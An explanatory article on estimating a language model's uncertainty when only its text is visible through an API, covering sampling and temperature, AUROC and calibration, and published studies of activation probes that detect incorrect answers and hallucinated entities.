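# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its text when its activations are hidden

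## What a text-only API returns and what uncertainty means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It writes about as fluently when it has no basis for an answer as when it can answer well, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each answer a numerical score for how far it can be trusted. A company might use the score to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, and a researcher might use it to find hallucinations, which are fluent false statements.

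Most people reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives a prompt over the internet and returns a response. The company that owns the model runs it on its own machines, and the user gets the text and little else. The model computes far more numbers than appear in the text, and work on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, suggests that some of those numbers carry information about whether an answer is true. Researchers disagree about how much a user who sees only text loses. Some argue that the hidden computations contain knowledge missing from the outputs. Others argue that a user can recover most of what matters by asking the same question many times, or can prompt the model for its confidence, or can use a second model to judge the text. Comparing these positions requires knowing what an API withholds and what a number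 called "uncertainty" measures.

### From question to text

A program called a tokenizer splits a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. These updated vectors are called activations, or hidden states. For a prompt of twelve tokens, the layers compute 12 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 1.6 million, before the model produces the first word of its answer.

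The next token depends directly on just one of those vectors, the one from the last layer at the last position. The model multiplies it by a matrix and gets one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more likely continuation. A formula called softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens have logits large enough to matter.

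| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token. Otherwise it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the prompt and runs the model again for the next one. Many services can also trim the list before the draw. top_k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When the model produces an end marker, the tokenizer converts the tokens back into text. Someone who reads "Canberra" in that text cannot tell whether it was drawn with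 a probability of 0.705 or 0.999.

Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, because the probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and logarithms turn that product into a sum. At T = 1 the three log-probabilities in the example are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so the log-probabilities determine the logits up to one constant added to all of them.

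### What each level of access shows

Users have one of three levels of access to a language model. With text-only access, they send prompts and read the generated text. With log-probability access, they also receive the logarithm of the probability of each output token, and often of a few alternatives. With full access, they can read the weights and activations, which in practice requires running an open-weight model on hardware they control.

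| Stage | Text-only access | Log-probability access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at each layer | no | no | yes |
| Logits | no | for a few tokens, up to a constant | yes |
| Probability of the token drawn | no | yes | yes |
| Probabilities of the other tokens | no | a few | all |
| Generated text | yes | yes | yes |

Even where text alone is enough in principle to recover a log-probability, doing so takes many calls. One call with log-probabilities gives the 0.705 for Canberra exactly. A text-only user has to repeat the question and count how often Canberra comes up. Ten calls give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.14, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes roughly 2,100 calls. Long answers are even harder to estimate this way, because the same wording may never come up twice.

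With full access to a model, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations, here whether an answer is correct. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions with known answers, saves the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token (often the last token of the answer), and labels each vector right or wrong. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·h + b) is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Scoring a new answer takes one activation vector and one dot product. Unlike counting repeated answers, a probe requires labelled training data. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information when it writes the answer.

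### What the commercial APIs return now

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main text services, still lists an option to return the log-probability of every output token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position. Users can also set the temperature between 0 and 2 and request up to 128 responses to a single prompt. But support for these options varies by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which generate a long stretch of working before their answer. The strongest current models are reasoning models.

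OpenAI has largely removed log-probabilities and custom sampling settings from its newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, custom values of temperature or top_p, or the reasoning setting "none", which switches reasoning off, according to that day's entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers moving to the newer models, requires requests to leave out temperature, top_p and the log-probability options whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning also cannot be switched off in GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as nearly as good as Astra at a lower price. It can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the rule implies that these models still return log-probabilities when it is.

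| OpenAI model | Can reasoning be off? | Log-probabilities | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | apparently, with reasoning off | apparently, with reasoning off |

OpenAI has since released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a third-party listing, dates the release to 17 November 2026 and reports that the API rejects requests with reasoning set to "none". If the rule for the GPT-6 family also applies to this model, it returns no log-probabilities either.

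Anthropic's API for its Claude models has not offered log-probabilities, and it reportedly stopped accepting temperature, top_p and top_k starting with Claude Opus 4.7. Google's Gemini API has had a setting that returns log-probabilities on only some models, so users have to test the model they want to use.

GPT-6 Astra does not return log-probabilities, so its users have text-only access in the strict sense and can learn about the model's alternative answers only by repeating the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a response of 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, costs 10 cents, and twenty cost $2. Twenty responses of the same length from GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million tokens, cost 2 cents. Switching to a model that can run without reasoning makes log-probabilities available again, but they describe the answer that model gives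 without reasoning, so they don't measure confidence in an answer reached by reasoning.

Losing the temperature setting has a less obvious effect. Repeated answers still vary, but the user no longer knows how much the provider has sharpened or flattened the probabilities behind them. In the table of cities above, the same logits produce Canberra in about seven draws out of ten at T = 1 and nearly nine out of ten at T = 0.5. A user who sees Canberra nine times out of ten cannot tell whether the model is fairly sure and sampled at an ordinary temperature, or less sure and sampled at a low one. The user also cannot set the temperature to zero to get the single most likely answer, or follow a published method that requires a particular value.

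Hidden reasoning adds a complication that log-probabilities would not fix. Write q for the question, r for the working and a for the answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every possible course of the working:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

A model's reasoning has usually determined its final answer before the model writes it. Suppose the reasoning concludes Canberra in 70% of runs and Sydney in 30%, and each run then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. Log-probabilities on the visible answer would show near-certainty in every run, although the model answers Canberra only about 70% of the time. Repeating the whole request samples new reasoning r as well as a new answer a, so it captures the disagreement between runs.

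A readable trace of the model's reasoning could help here, since it might contain a change of mind or an unresolved doubt, but OpenAI does not supply one. In its section on the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes encrypted reasoning items, which a developer can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read. OpenAI's reasoning settings also include a generate_summary option, and a summary is the most a user can expect to see. Anthropic and Google have returned summaries for many of their models since 2025. A summary can easily leave out a passing hesitation.

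Two features let a user recover some probability information. One is logit_bias, an option on OpenAI's reference page that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. If a model accepts this option with a temperature of zero, a user could raise the bias on "Sydney" step by step until the answer changes to "Sydney". In the example it changes at a bias of 1, which is the gap between the two logits, so the user has measured a hidden quantity from text alone. This takes many calls for a single pair of tokens, and OpenAI warns that the exact effect varies by model.

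The other is the Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and handles questions with a fixed range of answers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced that it was generally available from 22 October. One of its answer types, the "predicate", estimates the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison built a small tool for the service, and his *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) includes a sample query that asks whether an image, in a file named for two pelicans, contains any mammals. The service returned a probability of 0.0. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the service rounds the figure or processes it in some other way.

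A user could submit a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct, but the probability would come from Luna. For an answer that Astra wrote, it would therefore be a second model's estimate. There is little public evidence on how good the probabilities are. The storage company Box uses the service to route business documents and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. In a test on 30 insurance certificates, Box reported that route selection was about five times faster at the same accuracy. This result does not show whether the low-confidence cases were the ones that needed a reviewer.

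### Three meanings of uncertainty

Papers on this subject use "uncertainty" to mean at least three things, so even a user who could see every number the model computes would have to choose which one to estimate.

Uncertainty can mean the spread of the model's possible answers, or how much they would vary if the question were asked repeatedly. The spread depends on the model, the question and the sampling settings, and one can measure it without knowing the right answer. Uncertainty can also mean the chance that a particular answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as the model. Most users want to know this chance, and the spread is at best evidence for it.

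The remaining sense of uncertainty concerns its cause. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and aleatoric when the question has several acceptable answers or the outcome is random, as with the roll of a die. The difference matters in practice because a user can fix an ambiguous question by rewording it, but needs another source to fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

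A model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the information to answer it. Suppose a user asks a model a hundred times, "Who won the 2022 World Cup?", and gets Argentina 60 times, England 25 times and Australia 15 times. Argentina won the men's football tournament, England the men's Twenty20 cricket tournament and Australia the women's cricket tournament, so all hundred answers are correct on some reading of the question. If the user adds the words "men's football", the answer might be Argentina every time. Now suppose the same model gives three names in the same proportions for the architect of a small-town railway station. At most one name is right, so at least 40 of the hundred answers are wrong, and rewording the question won't help. Answers can also be wrong without varying, as when a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney"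 all hundred times.

The usual measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. Both of the 60–25–15 splits have an entropy of 0.94, so nothing in the counts distinguishes them. A standard identity from information theory shows what would. With A for the answer and R for the reading of the question,

H(A) = I(A; R) + H(A | R)

The mutual information, I(A; R), is the part of the spread that comes from different readings, and H(A | R) is the spread that remains within a reading. For the World Cup question, if each reading leads to one answer, the whole 0.94 is mutual information. The railway station question has only one reading, so the whole 0.94 is H(A | R). A text-only user can approximate the split by writing out the possible readings and asking about each one separately. The accuracy of this method depends on the user's list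 of readings, and it doesn't show how much weight the model gave each reading in the original question.

### How to read AUROC and calibration

Most studies of uncertainty treat it as the chance that an answer is correct. They grade a method on whether it scores correct answers above incorrect ones and, separately, on whether its scores match how often answers are correct. The table illustrates both qualities with three sets of confidence scores for the same five invented answers.

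| Answer | Correct? | Score X | Score Y | Score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | no | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| D | yes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| E | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Score X correctly puts E below A, B and D, and C below A and B, but it wrongly puts C above D. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.83.

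Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are right. Score X averages 0.80 over the five answers, but only three of them (60%) are correct, so it is overconfident by 0.20. Studies with more data group answers into bins by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error. If A, B and C form one bin and D and E another, Score X has gaps of 0.23 and 0.15, and its expected calibration error is also 0.20.

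Score Y is Score X minus 0.20 for every answer. The order of the answers is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the calibration error falls to 0.04. Score Z gives every answer 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated because three of the five answers are right, but every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help a user choose which answers to check. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because a user with some labelled answers can learn a correction like the one that turns X into Y. No correction that preserves the order can raise the AUROC.

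A hidden temperature setting distorts calibration more than ranking. When a provider samples at a low temperature, answers agree more often, which inflates any confidence estimate based on that agreement. If the estimate rises for every question, doubtful questions still tend to score lower than safe ones, although the order can change when a question has many competing answers.

AUROC also does not directly measure how many errors a reviewer would catch. A reviewer with time to check only the two answers with the lowest Score X would check D and E. Only one of those is wrong, and C, which is also wrong but has a confidence of 0.85, would go unchecked. The reviewer would miss half the errors despite an AUROC of 0.83, and the missed errors are those to which the method gave the highest confidence. AUROC also depends on the test questions. If a test mixes very easy questions with very hard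 ones, any score that tracks difficulty will have a high AUROC, even if it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions of the same kind.

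## The case that hidden activations hold what outputs omit

Some researchers argue that a language model's activations contain much information about whether an answer is true, and that only part of it affects the text the model writes. If they are right, a user who reads the text, or even the token probabilities, misses some of this information and could not recover it by repeating the question. Researchers can test the argument on open-weight models by comparing how well activations and outputs predict the same errors.

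In an early version of this argument, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argued that a model needs some representation of truth to predict what comes next. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe the idea as a misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss the other planets. A model with such a representation can still make errors, because it writes one token at a time and cannot take a word back. For example, GPT-4 gave a false ending to a sentence that began "Pluto is the smallest", which has few true endings.

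To test the idea, they collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and ran them through two open-weight models. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, the network's accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT itself reached 54% when shown a few labelled examples and asked to judge the next statement.

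The probability of a sentence was also a poor guide to its truth, because probability depends heavily on length and word frequency. OPT gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The network scored the false sentence at 0.03 for truth and the true one at 0.90. It was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, reaching at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some labelled sentences to adjust its threshold. GPT-4 classified 84% of the same sentences correctly from the text alone.

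### How to build a correctness probe

Later studies mostly test probes on answers that the model wrote itself. Researchers label each answer right or wrong, either by string matching or by using another language model to compare it with the reference answer. They usually drop refusals, since anyone can recognise those from the text.

The next step is to choose a layer and a token. A 20-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B has 640 activation vectors, one for each token at each of the model's 32 layers. Layers near the input mostly represent the words themselves, and the last layer is specialised for choosing the next token, so the best layer is often in between. The researcher trains a separate probe for each candidate layer and position, compares them on a validation set, and measures the best one on a separate test set. Its validation score would overstate its performance, because the best of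 several hundred probes scores well partly by luck.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It chooses the weight vector w and the constant b that minimise

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖², where pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the activation vector for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. Giving a wrong answer a 0.9 probability of being right adds 2.30, while giving it 0.6 adds 0.92. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because a probe on this model has 4,097 adjustable numbers and often only a few thousand labelled answers, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the data. To check for this, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels at random and trained the network again. It fitted 62.5% of the shuffled labels and 86.4% of the real ones, so memorisation alone does not explain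 its performance.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple because a large classifier might compute the answer itself. A logistic regression can only measure how far an activation vector lies along one direction. If that measurement is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, the model has already computed most of what is needed to tell them apart.

### The signal in the exact answer tokens

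Which token a probe reads matters a great deal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four models, two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. The models could answer at any length, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the prompt. This team also read the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford", which determine whether the response is correct. They used another model to find these tokens automatically.

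The baselines for the probes were scores computed from token probabilities or logits, and P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences built around gender stereotypes.

| Model and dataset | Best token-probability score | Best P(True) score | Probe on last token | Probe on exact answer |
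|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the Mistral probe reached 0.85, against 0.75 for the best token-probability score. The probe on the last token reached only 0.71, so a badly placed probe could have led the researchers to conclude that activations add nothing. The probes' advantage over the best output-based score ranges from 0.04 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.33 for Mistral on WinoBias.

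Part of this signal concerns the question rather than the particular answer. A probe on the last token of the question reached 0.76 for Mistral on TriviaQA before the model had written anything, so it could only have detected whether this was the kind of question the model tends to get right. Probes can also pick up surface features of the wording, which a user who sees only the text could detect too.

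Orgad and colleagues tested whether the activations distinguish between answers to the same question by sampling 30 answers per question and using the probe to select one. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including some where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. The probe added little when the model was already mostly right.

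The team also sorted the TriviaQA questions by how the 30 answers were distributed, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single response. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

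### Why probes fail on new tasks

A company using a probe would need it to work on questions unlike those in the training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes' AUROCs were only slightly higher than those of a token-probability score on the same questions, though most were above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a general internal signal for truth. The method also favored the probes. If a probe ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, the team counted it as 0.7, although a user with no labels for the new task would not know to reverse the ranking.

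Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, both among datasets that test factual recall and among datasets that test common sense. On tasks that need other skills, they were no better or worse than scores from the logits.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, namely that activations contain information about correctness on a particular kind of task, and that a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind can find it. They do not support the idea of a single truth signal that works for any question. A user with full access to the model but no labelled examples of the task may therefore gain little over a user with only log-probabilities.

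Later work suggests that the information is present in each dataset but lies along different directions. In an extreme case, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two datasets' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08.

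A probe can confuse true and false when a statement is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements without "not". In layers 4 to 10, their AUROCs on negated statements were near zero, so they labelled almost every true one false and every false one true. This would happen if the early layers represented whether the words belong together. "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" belong together even in the false statement "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". Probes from the middle layers worked well on statements with and without "not".

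Training on several datasets at once improves transfer to new ones. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained on three datasets and tested on one it had left out, the AUROC for Qwen2-7B rose by 0.31 on one test set and 0.28 on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not carry over to the study's basic types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. This is weaker evidence of a general signal than a test on a left-out dataset, because the probe had seen examples of each domain. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described transfer between datasets as challenging.

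Another approach is to measure how activations change from layer to layer. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) used softmax to turn each layer's activation vector into a probability distribution. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, for every pair of layers. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives a 32 × 32 table, or 1,024 numbers in place of the 4,096 in a single activation vector. A classifier trained on these tables ranked answers slightly less well than an ordinary probe on familiar datasets. On new datasets it ranked them slightly better, by up to 2.86 percentage points of AUPRC, a ranking measure that, like AUROC, uses no fixed threshold. The classifier's probabilities on these new datasets were also much more accurate than the probe's.

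In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (March 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues also follow activations through the layers as the model writes. They report that their score separated right answers from wrong ones better than existing methods, including methods that sample many answers, on several question-answering datasets. The score needs only one answer, so with full access to the model it also takes much less compute than sampling.

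### Right answers that the model never gives

Because a mix of easy and hard questions can inflate an AUROC, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared only answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method S, which gives a number to any proposed answer. For a question q,

K(q; S) = (1 / |Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

The sum runs over Ω, the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã. The bracket is 1 when the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs in the right order. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the study used one wording to save computation. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

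The same definition works for scores from activations and scores from outputs. The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internal computations has a significantly higher average K, in the statistical sense, than every score that uses only its token probabilities. Nobody can test every possible output-based score, so they tested three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

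The study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its roughly 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, added the model's answer at temperature 0, and had a language model grade them all. They also added the dataset's reference answer if it wasn't already among them.

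The internal score came from a logistic regression on the activations for a question and a proposed answer. The team trained it mostly on questions the model could answer. For each one, they paired the correct answer the model gave at temperature zero with a wrong answer, found by sampling repeatedly at a high temperature. These pairs train the regression to distinguish between answers to the same question instead of estimating how hard the question is.

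The probe had a higher average K than all three output-side scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-side score. For example, if the best output-side score put 50% of pairs in the right order, a 40% gap would mean that the probe put 70% in the right order. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best output-side score in every case. On Llama it was much better than the other two, which explains most of the difference between the models. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore reveal some of the information that seems hidden in the original answer.

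One question for Gemma, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", shows how the scores differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also a BMW engine. The researchers accepted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
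| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) puts "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure because the correct answer must score strictly higher. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

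A user who asked Gemma this question twenty times would, on average, get "BMW" about fifteen times and would probably never see "Volvo". That agreement would look like moderately strong evidence for the wrong company. The probe ranks the answers perfectly here, but its probabilities are not well calibrated. It gives "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5 and scores "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

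Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and on 56% of questions all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the list and scored it with the probe. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model give the reference answer a probability below 0.01 and that no correct answer appear in any wording.

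This is the study's best evidence that activations hold information that sampling cannot reveal. It is more surprising because every correct training example was an answer the model gave at temperature zero, so a probe that had merely learned to favour likely answers would have ranked an answer the model never sampled near the bottom. However, the added answers came from a database and may differ in form from the model's own, which could give the probe an unintended clue.

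The practical benefit was smaller than the gap in K. The researchers used each method to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples and measured the accuracy of the chosen answers, averaged over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature zero, one answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Highest probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |

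A user who sees only the text could choose the most frequent answer, and the probe beat that method by only 1.7 percentage points. The larger gain, to 32.0%, requires someone to supply the right answer first, because a probe can recognise a right answer but does not generate one.

The output-side scores in this study also use more information than a text-only API returns. Computing the probability of "Volvo Buses" requires running the model on an answer it did not write and reading each token's probability. OpenAI's log-probability option covers only tokens the model outputs, so its users could not get this number directly. They could get P(True), which needs the probability of only one output token. A text-only user would have to estimate P(True) by asking repeatedly whether an answer is correct and counting the replies. Separating the scores of 0.980 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.926 for "Volvo"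 by two standard errors would take roughly 120 calls per answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tried one score that needs only text. They asked the models to state their confidence on scales such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 100, but dropped the score because the results were poor. The 40% gap therefore compares full access with something better than text-only access, and it could well be larger for a user who sees only text. Better use of the outputs might shrink the gap, though. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that most of the apparently hidden information in a yes-or-no logic test was in the model's logits.

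### Long answers

Most of these experiments use questions with short answers, but people often ask models for several paragraphs, in which true and false details appear together. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

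Training the probe required labels for individual words in long texts. The team used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find the entities in each response and check them. They tested this labeling system by planting errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. It caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Labeling mistakes limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely anyone can measure its performance.

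The researchers compared the probes with two scores based on token probabilities and with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The researchers also trained a stronger version of the probe with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which makes small changes to the model's weights. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

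| Test set | Best output-side score | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe is better evidence of what the original activations contain, since LoRA changes the model to make it a better detector. The probe's advantage is largest on long answers. It generalized to a new subject, since its training data included no HealthBench questions, and it also worked on mathematics, which has no entities to check. It generalized better than Orgad and colleagues found, perhaps because the training set was larger and more varied. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

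The comparison with sampling has limits. Semantic entropy was designed for short answers, and the team had to adapt it to long ones. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, against 0.92 for the linear probe, and semantic entropy narrowly beat the probe on MATH.

Even the best probe would miss many errors. On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the fabricated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. In an answer with 40 genuine entities and 10 fabricated ones, it would flag about four of the genuine ones and seven of the fabricated ones. The researchers also let the probe stop the model and substitute "I don't know" when its score got too high. Reducing false answers by a useful amount this way meant losing about half of the correct ones.

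Another of their results complicates the case for hidden activations. They trained LoRA probes on five models and used each one to check text that the other four had written. The AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. The checking model read the finished text and computed its own activations, without access to the writing model's. A text-only user could do the same with an answer from a commercial API, so much of the probes' success on long answers does not depend on the writing model's activations. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a smaller model lacks some of the needed facts, and the gap is likely to be wider for the strongest commercial models.

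### Where the signal comes from

A probe's score alone does not show whether the evidence came from the model's processing of the question or from the answer's own words. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these sources in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using 12 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. In these models, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they blocked attention to the key words, "capital" and "South Carolina", and ran the probe again.

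The researchers called an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped between right and wrong, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. This definition guarantees some difference between the groups, so they tested the distinction in other ways. When they gave the model only its answer, without the question, the probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Replacing the key words with words from another question also flipped the prediction more often for question-anchored answers.

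The models were more accurate on question-anchored answers, which tended to concern well-known people and things, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that when a model has stored the relevant fact, the signal comes from matching the answer to the question, and when it has not, the probe relies on patterns in the answer itself. A text-only user already has the answer and could give it to another model. The question-anchored signal is more likely to be lost behind an API, since it depends on what the original model has stored.

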